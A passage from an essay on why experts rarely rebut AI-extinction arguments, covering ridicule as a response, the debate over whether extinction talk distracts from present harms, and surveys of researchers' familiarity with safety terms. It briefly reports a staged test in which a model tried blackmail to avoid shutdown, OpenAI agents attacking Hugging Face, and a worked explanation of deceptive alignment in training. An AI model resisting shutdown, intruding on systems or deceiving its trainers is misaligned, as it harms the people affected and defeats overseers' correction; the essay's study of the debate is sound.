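Ridicule might avoid this problem, since it lets an expert respond without suggesting that the claim deserves respect. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who co-wrote the book *The AI Con*, use it heavily on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. The news site 404 Media interviewed them for an episode called *Ridicule as Praxis* and advertised it as explaining why ridicule works to keep technology companies' claims in check.

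Bender denies that she has opted out of the discussion. In January 2026 she answered two AI enthusiasts: Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who had written about "AI denialism", and Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. By her account, Mollick had said that critics who call AI a scam take no part in working out how to limit its harms. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) replies that her opponents "don't get to set the terms of debate", and that she and Hanna wrote their book to "reject the framing shared by the AI boosters and AI doomers" and to draw attention to the harms of making and using AI systems.

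She is right that rejecting a framing is a way of taking part. But the premises she lists as rejected are those of AI enthusiasts: that AI is a thing, that it is inevitable, that it has promise, and that it will bring unlimited productivity. The extinction argument needs at most the first, and one could restate it without the term "AI", as a claim about software that plans towards goals. Her objection to the framing doesn't answer any of the argument's five steps.

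Bender and Hanna (2026) come closer to those steps in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an hour-long episode from May. They and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, play clips from the Sanders panel and heckle them. Some of the heckling is only mockery. Bender complains about Tegmark breathing into his microphone and suggests that the machine learning researcher David Krueger get "citation needed" tattooed on his forehead. When Krueger compares building superintelligence to summoning an alien species, Hanna says that witches who sell on the craft site Etsy deserve more credit for their summoning.

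Several real objections come up between the jokes:

| Claim on the panel | Objection on the podcast | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Countries should agree a treaty, as they did on nuclear weapons | Bombs exist and people decide how to use them (Maréchal); treaties bind governments, but companies build AI (Bender) | whether AI could act for itself; policy |
| AI progress keeps beating expectations | Test scores don't show ability at real work, and the answers may have been in the training data (Hanna and Bender) | the rise in capability |
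| A model tried blackmail to avoid being shut down | It was a staged test, and the model was producing interactive fiction (Hanna and Bender) | resistance to correction |
| We keep animals in zoos because we are smarter | Intelligence may not decide who dominates (Hanna); viruses can kill us too (Bender) | permanent loss of control |

The objection about test scores is the best of these. Hanna cites research on how AI companies create and choose the tests they are judged by, and a defender of the argument would have to show that higher scores reflect abilities that matter outside the test.

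The blackmail objection is partly right. Tegmark called it an experiment, but he told the story as though a real chief executive had been having an affair. Still, when a model's output controls an email account, the email gets sent even if the model is "only" writing fiction. Bender herself describes AI agents as text generators connected to other software, so that they take random actions in the world. Two months later, OpenAI's agents took actions that were far from random when they attacked Hugging Face.

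The other two are weaker. Viruses show that something can kill us without being intelligent, but a very intelligent system could still be dangerous. Governments also make treaties about what private companies may do, as they did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Maréchal's point about bombs mostly restates the disagreement, because the panel worries that AI agents, unlike bombs, would act for themselves.

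At times the podcast's speakers attack a version of the argument that its defenders needn't accept. Maréchal says the worry is about a conscious, "super sentient" machine, but none of the argument's five steps mentions consciousness. She also claims an overwhelming scientific consensus that the idea is "cuckoo", which is hard to reconcile with the split among Gates's interviewees. Hanna is more accurate when she grants that Hinton and Bengio have "all this scientific credibility", although she thinks they have lost their way.

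Bender also says that people should stop calling the panellists scientists. Levy thinks attacks on a speaker's credentials are often a fair response to higher-order evidence, because they address what the audience is relying on. But the attack has to be accurate, and Krueger, one of the panellists, is a machine learning researcher.

Bender and Hanna's practice doesn't fit well with the worry that answering the arguments gives them credibility, since they spent an hour on the panel and played clips of it to their own audience. Maréchal even argues for more exposure. She says that policy people in Washington politely pretend that nobody really believes in extinction by AI, and she wants them to read about the people who do, because she expects this to appall them. Mockery may prevent listeners from concluding that the arguments deserve respect, but Schmid and Betsch's results can't support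 this, because the advocates they studied explained what was wrong with a claim instead of only mocking it.

In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Bender (2024) writes that she will not have conversations with people who don't take her humanity as given. This refusal had nothing to do with extinction. She was responding to people who ask how they can know that she isn't a "stochastic parrot", her and her co-authors' term for a language model that strings words together without meaning. She also doesn't avoid opponents in general. In March 2025 she publicly debated whether chatbots understand language with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who thinks artificial general intelligence is plausible (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025).

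### Refusing a stage and refusing to read

The concern about giving the arguments credibility is strongest for formal debates. A debate puts the two sides on equal terms, and the audience may remember little except that it took place. The organiser also decides who speaks and for how long. Declining a debate is often sensible, even for an expert who has a good answer to the arguments.

A written rebuttal has fewer of these drawbacks. The author controls the format, can take as much space as each premise needs, and can address an argument without promoting any particular person. Some people will hear about the paper without reading it, but a journal article on instrumental convergence attracts few of them. An expert who is still uneasy could link to someone else's rebuttal and add a sentence about where she agrees.

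Reading the arguments in private doesn't give them credibility, since nobody will think more highly of Bostrom because a researcher read his book at home. An expert who hasn't looked at the arguments therefore needs a different excuse, such as lack of time.

This reason is also hard to reconcile with short public dismissals. An expert who thinks any response gives the arguments credibility should say nothing about them. If she tells a newspaper that they are nonsense, she has responded publicly without explaining why she thinks so.

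## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful AI systems for six months. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a reply. DAIR (2023) agreed with a few of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". It objected that the letter ignored present harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. DAIR wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

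More people made the complaint after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement in May. Gebru compared the constant talk of extinction to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with junk traffic so that real users can't get through. Citing her comparison, Yacine Jernite, a machine learning researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat the next day that the subject "takes the air out of more pressing issues". In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the DAIR engineer Dylan Baker said that such talk distracts the public and regulators. *Nature* published an editorial that June headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Jecker (2024) argued similarly in an academic journal that extinction grabs headlines at the expense of questions such as who benefits from AI.

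People who call extinction a distraction may be making any of four claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **News coverage:** stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms.
- **Law and funding:** lawmakers and funders do less about present harms than they otherwise would.
- **A researcher's own hours:** time spent answering extinction arguments is time not spent on present harms.

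An experiment can test the claim about public concern, and counting stories could test the claim about news. The claim about law and funding is harder to test because that requires estimating what lawmakers and funders would otherwise have done. A diary would be enough to test the last claim.

Critics don't always make all four. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that worry "is in infinite supply" but research funding and attention are not. He could therefore accept that the public can worry about both kinds of harm and still think that funding research on one leaves less money for the other.

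### When is attention misplaced?

Even if talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, that is bad only if the attention was doing more good there. This depends partly on how likely extinction is. DAIR called the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imaginary, so it had already decided that the warning was false.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that *Nature*'s editors decided this too quickly. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, so even a risk that small would deserve some attention. Price doubts that the editors had the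 expertise to show that the risk was low enough to dismiss.

Price's principle doesn't require extinction to be infinitely bad, so a present harm that kills more people can outweigh 800 expected deaths. If extinction were infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero would outweigh every present harm, which is what some people worry this kind of reasoning implies. Price also considers the objection that anyone could block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny, though as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, those probabilities have little support.

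Price's principle covers when a risk is worth considering, but not how much time it should get or who should spend that time. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. When it appeared, the pandemic was still going on and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. The essay adds that if the company leaders who signed the statement really thought their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. The essay's challenge was fair in 2023, but like the complaint that the danger is too far off, it gets weaker as the proposed dates get closer.

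Many people who worry about extinction say there is no need to choose between addressing that risk and addressing present harms. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them, according to *Popular Science*. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *Time*, makes the same point. Even if people should address both, newspapers, governments and funders may not manage to do so.

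### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans; the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

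Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its immediate risks, and the third's about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

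Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Across the three studies, they rated:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause or be capable of causing the outcome;
- likelihood, or how likely the outcome is within the next ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with reading nothing (0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third). If the distraction claim is right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows what happened to those ratings.

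| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

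A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few P values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. As a critic would predict, people in that study who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The third study didn't reproduce this. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that the true effect there was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The unweighted average of the two studies is a fall of roughly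 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and could easily be chance.

In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps many people gave a high number to anything that sounded bad. If so, the ratings don't show much about how they would rank the two.

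Another weakness of ratings as a test of distraction is that someone can rate every harm highly but can't read every article or go to every protest. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks or say whether they would sign a petition, which is closer to a real trade-off, but the article's main results cover only the ratings. Participants also read just five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for months. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is a fair summary of the results and is more careful than the title of Hoes and Gilardi's article.

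### News coverage

Newspapers have to trade coverage of extinction against coverage of present harms, because a front page has room for only a few stories. Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that public discussion treated extinction as the dominant view of AI. She said it had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine learning conference that same month, and that the few researchers who raised it felt marginalised. Riedl complained that reporters often presented existential threats as fact.

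Both may have been right about the coverage. But an extinction story could replace a story about biased hiring software, or one unrelated to AI, such as a football story. It could also lead an editor with no previous interest in AI to commission the story about hiring software. The amount of coverage extinction gets doesn't show which of these happens most.

Coverage of AI extinction risk has varied a lot since 2023, which could help test whether it displaces coverage of present harms. By March 2026 it had declined so much that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated it as a thing of the past. It returned six months later. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, in which he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. If extinction stories displace stories about present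 harms, present harms should have made up a larger share of AI coverage in the quiet years and a smaller share in September 2026. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues made that comparison.

Anyone who argues that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms has to decide what counts as a present harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which harmed an actual company, and people on both sides of the debate used the incident as evidence about extinction.

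### Law and funding

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Nature*'s editors were similarly worried that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race one another and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

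Swoboda and colleagues turned complaints of this kind into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - politicians focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

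Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They also point out that extra money can pay for work on present problems.

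Executives are prominent too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to the power and money executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks.

There is less evidence on how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues note that in February 2024 Google switched off its Gemini image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and Google's chief executive called the results "unacceptable". This shows that a company will deal with a present harm that brings it embarrassing press coverage, but it is weak evidence of what the company's lobbyists discuss with officials at other times.

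Their best evidence is about lawmakers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. They accept that the British government emphasised existential risk at its 2023 AI Safety Summit, but think this is natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits spend more time on global warming than on habitat loss.

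Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a budget on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, but readers can check the argument themselves.

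The main problem is that the evidence doesn't show how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Suppose a committee of lawmakers held five hearings on present harms one year and eight the next, when it also held four on extinction. Extinction bills take up lawmakers' time even when the governor vetoes them, so without the talk of extinction the committee might have held ten hearings on present harms in the second year instead of eight. Or it might have held only six, if the frightening headlines got its members interested in AI.

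The same problem affects Grunewald's 2023 analysis, on which Swoboda and colleagues base much of their conclusion. Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown as extinction became a bigger topic, that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting funding, and that policymakers were not ignoring present harms. This rules out a collapse in attention or money. But interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing after ChatGPT, so present harms might have gained more attention without the talk of extinction. Searches also measure public curiosity, and are weak evidence about law or funding.

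The September 2026 review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the question as still contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented harms. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the claim, that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

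Work on extinction and work on present harms compete for funding only if they draw on the same money. A government agency with a fixed budget for AI research may well have to choose between them. But a donor who pays for work on extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case a group that studies present harms, such as DAIR, would have got nothing either way.

Some laws could also reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards and his co-authors argue that concentrating on present concerns, such as military misuse of AI, would also help to prevent longer-term existential risks. Attention to extinction should sometimes help with present harms too. If a law forced companies to let outsiders test their systems, the tests could reveal both bias and resistance to shutdown.

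So the claim about law and funding could still be true. The critics who make it have offered little evidence, and their opponents have mostly shown that the effect isn't enormous.

### Do researchers really worry more about present harms?

A large survey suggests that most experts do have worries other than extinction, so their talk of present harms may not be just a polite excuse for not replying. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The question was open-ended and did not mention extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (autumn 2025) reports the results from 3,718 answers, most of which she sorted into topics by hand.

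Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, and alignment and control in 4.0%. The percentages for all topics add up to well over 100, so some answers must have covered more than one. At most 7.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk or alignment and control.

The other 93% don't necessarily dismiss extinction. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of it could worry more about misinformation because she sees misinformation every day. "Malicious use" might also include someone designing a pathogen with AI, which belongs to the other family of extinction arguments. Karanam notes that few of the researchers who mentioned misuse said what kind they had in mind.

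The researchers' worries also don't match DAIR's very well. Misinformation ranks high on both lists, but only 3.9% of the answers mentioned the concentration of power, and 1.1% mentioned how companies obtain training data. Bias came up in 4.5%, barely more than alignment and control. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers worry about something other than extinction, but weaker evidence that they share the priorities of critics who emphasize present harms.

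The complaint about distraction is also older than the headlines of 2023. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to concerns that Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised in *Nature* in 2016. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from 2022, a humanities scholar says that books like Bostrom's make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Few of Gates's interviewees raised the issue that year, so the headlines may have made the complaint more common.

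### A researcher's own hours

Of the people quoted so far, Jernite comes closest to explaining why he didn't write a reply. He told VentureBeat it was "tempting" to draft a counter-letter to the Center for AI Safety's statement, but he wouldn't. He said people could spend a lot of time and energy finding flaws in such statements, and he found it more useful, and better for his mental health, to keep working on "the things that matter". He added that you can't push back every five minutes.

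None of the research on the public, the press or lawmakers counts against this, because even if everyone else can attend to both subjects, Jernite can't use the same hour for both. If a rebuttal takes 150 hours, as in the earlier invented example, a researcher who tests hiring software for bias would lose almost a month of testing by writing one. That testing could easily be worth more than her rebuttal, especially if someone else could write a better one.

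But the excuse works only for people who would otherwise spend the time on present harms. If a researcher works on making speech recognition slightly more accurate, writing a rebuttal wouldn't take any time away from the fight against bias. She may have other good reasons to decline. The London survey doesn't show how many researchers are in her position, because its questions were about what they worry about, not what they work on.

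Jernite also said that the statements had "so many logical holes", but he didn't name any in the interview. His point about time doesn't depend on whether the statements are right.

The other three claims don't support silence nearly as well. If extinction arguments are wrong and are taking money and attention from present harms, a convincing rebuttal would help the people who suffer those harms, because it might persuade editors, lawmakers and funders to focus less on extinction.

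Gebru compares alarming statements about extinction to the junk traffic that attackers send to keep a server busy. Experts who replied to every such statement would have no time for anything else, just as a server under attack can't process every request. Engineers respond to these attacks by writing a filter that recognises junk and blocks it. A detailed rebuttal could work in the same way, since any researcher who faced a new statement built on the same premises could link to it and get back to work. The critics who think extinction talk does the most damage should therefore be the keenest to see a good rebuttal published, even if they have good reason to leave the writing to somebody else.

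## How hard is it for an outsider to enter the debate?

Anyone writing such a rebuttal first has to know the arguments well. Several of Gates's interviewees said they would need to learn more before they could work on alignment. The 40 hours in the earlier example were only a guess at how long that takes. Researchers have studied what machine learning experts know about the subject and what they like to read, but not how long a newcomer needs to catch up.

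### One sentence, written twice

Much of the debate takes place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have developed their own vocabulary. This sentence is invented, but a regular reader would find nothing odd about it:

> A deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser will play along in training for instrumentally convergent reasons, then defect off-distribution.

A machine learning researcher might put it like this:

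> Training may produce a model that plans towards an objective that differs from the one in the loss function. If the model can tell that it is in training, and that poor scores would change its objective, it has a reason to score well for now. Later, on inputs unlike its training data, it may pursue its own objective instead.

The second version is much longer, but it shows her where to object. She might doubt that training gives models stable objectives, or that a model could know enough about its own training to plan around it. The first version hides both assumptions in the phrase "deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser".

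Marius Hobbhahn made translations of this kind while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) lists several that never mention extinction. One is that models are not robust to inputs unlike their training data, which could cause problems once the models are very powerful. Some of the academics he met thought that "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. One of his readers had searched for some of the field's terms and found them only on LessWrong and in blog posts.

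LessWrong members can find outsiders' writing just as hard to read. When someone posted the opening of an academic study of the AI safety community on the forum, the first commenter complained of large blocks of text and said the main point was hard to find.

### Forums instead of journals

That study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety now form one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They describe a typical newcomer as a computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* with friends, takes a job at an AI company and reads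 research on the forums in her spare time.

That route suits someone who wants to join the community. A speech recognition researcher who only wants to check an argument has no study group to explain the terms and may not want to spend years among people who mostly accept the conclusion.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why so much AI safety research skips peer review. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of this research.) Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who expect human-level AI within two years may also feel they don't have time to write papers.

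LessWrong has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read it, but becoming a member requires "significant trust" from existing members, which a writer can earn by, for example, posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. So a critic who wants to reply there must first earn the trust of people whose views she may be attacking.

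Many academics distrust work published this way. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even unreviewed ones, but not blog posts.

David Krueger urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues. His *Publish or perish* (2023) summarises their answers, which were that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. One of his readers pointed out that publication is a public good, so proponents have too little reason to write for doubters, just as doubters have too little to write rebuttals.

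Forum posts are free and often easier to read than papers. One alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience replied to Krueger that after two years of posts and correspondence, far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the time on journal articles. But he sought those neuroscientists out, which another reader called unusual.

### Which text should she start with?

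Suppose our researcher accepts all this and asks for something to read. Hobbhahn names three texts that he found useful to send to academics. Vael Gates and Collin Burns chose eight introductions to study which ones machine learning researchers preferred, and Severin Field chose three warnings about technological risk for a survey experiment. The lists contain 13 different works. Only *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, appears on more than one list, Gates and Burns's and Field's.

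This makes it easy to tell a critic that she hasn't read enough. Yampolskiy, for example, has a category for sceptics who are "ignorant of literature". The reply is sometimes fair. Someone who says that AI can't be dangerous because it has no feelings has missed the point of instrumental convergence, which she could learn from a few pages of reading. But the reply is only useful if the person giving it names a text and explains which of the critic's objections it answers. Otherwise, she could read Bostrom, be told that she should have read Carlsmith, and then be told that the field has moved on since both.

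An outsider can protect herself by saying at the start which version of the argument she is answering, as Thorstad does with Carlsmith's six premises. A defender can still say that another version is better, but can't say that she misunderstood this one because she hadn't read the others.

### What Field's respondents knew

Field surveyed people on how well they knew some of the debate's vocabulary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025). Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 answered. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were doctoral students. To qualify as an expert, someone needed a peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning job. The safety researchers came mostly from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also supported the survey.

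Respondents rated each term on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of the term or had only heard of it (the bottom two answers).

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
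| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

Scalable oversight means checking the work of AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. Safety researchers knew the first four terms better than academics and people in industry did, but knew the machine learning terms slightly less well.

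Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the body of the paper, 21% is the share who said they knew the term well or fairly well. In the table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it must therefore be at least 37%, and could be much higher, since the 63% includes people who recognised only the name.

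People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Most machine learning researchers do roughly this in their daily work, yet 43% of respondents barely knew the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence".

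A critic also doesn't need to know all four safety terms. The five-step extinction argument uses instrumental convergence and the idea of alignment. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposed solution, so she can dispute the argument without having heard of it.

### What they thought of the objections

Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned the most frequent ones into nine statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

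| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
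| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

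Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger is real and that the people warning about it exaggerate it.

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who think future AI will be a tool also tend to think that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. People who expect AI to act like an agent tend to think that it will have a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry.

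The column for safety researchers is based on very few people. Field says that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of the 111. But the percentages for the four professional groups fit a total of 86 people much better, which would mean eight safety researchers. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, so seven people probably answered these questions. With two fewer respondents, the averages could have been quite different.

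### Does not knowing the terms cause doubt?

People who knew the safety terms well were generally more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

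The causation could easily run the other way. A researcher who finds the worry plausible has a reason to read more and learn the vocabulary, while one who thinks it silly stops reading early. A third factor, such as having friends who work in AI safety, could also produce both.

The correlations are also weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that the risks are overstated have a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The seven safety researchers may be responsible for most of that. If all seven know the term well, as their job practically requires, and knowing it is unrelated to opinion among everyone else, a rough calculation from Field's published averages still gives a correlation of about −0.2.

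A better test is to teach people something and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this within the survey by assigning each respondent at random to one of four short readings, which took less than five minutes:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, on why alignment is hard;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies;
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid AI progress;
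- a *Wired* article about AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk, for comparison.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and strongly contrasting readings had similar effects. Readers found Russell's piece the most convincing.

Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a fairly large effect. Five minutes is also very little time for an explanation. The result counts against the idea that one good article would persuade the sceptics, but it can't show what 40 hours of study would do. Respondents' comments suggest that some of them understood what they read and rejected it. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization", and another objected to predicting the future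 by extending a line on a graph.

### What machine learning researchers like to read

Gates and Burns, in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, gave about 28 randomly chosen conference authors all eight of their introductions. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their overall ranking, from most to least preferred, was:

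1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk on the 97 interviews
3. Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
8. Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

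The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Their most common complaints were that the texts were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and existential risk, and offered too little empirical evidence. Gates's own talk ranked second, which may look like a conflict of interest, although the participants did the rating. This was a small pilot study and everyone had the same suggested reading order, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

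Steinhardt, who ranked first, has his own explanation for this preference, which Field quotes. He says engineers start from problems in current systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible today. To follow the philosophers' arguments, a researcher trained as an engineer has to learn a different way of reasoning as well as new terms.

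One reader of the study noticed that the two least popular authors, Cotra and Carlsmith, were probably the most direct about existential risk. If a colleague recommends the introductions that machine learning researchers enjoy, a would-be critic may therefore finish them without meeting the argument she was supposed to answer. Carlsmith's introduction is the least popular of the eight, but his argument is one of the easiest to rebut because its premises are numbered.

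The study offers mild encouragement about how much time an outsider needs. Participants watched or read only the first 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk and the first 48 minutes of Gates's, so a researcher could get a decent overview in an afternoon, close to the two hours that were worthwhile in the earlier example.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

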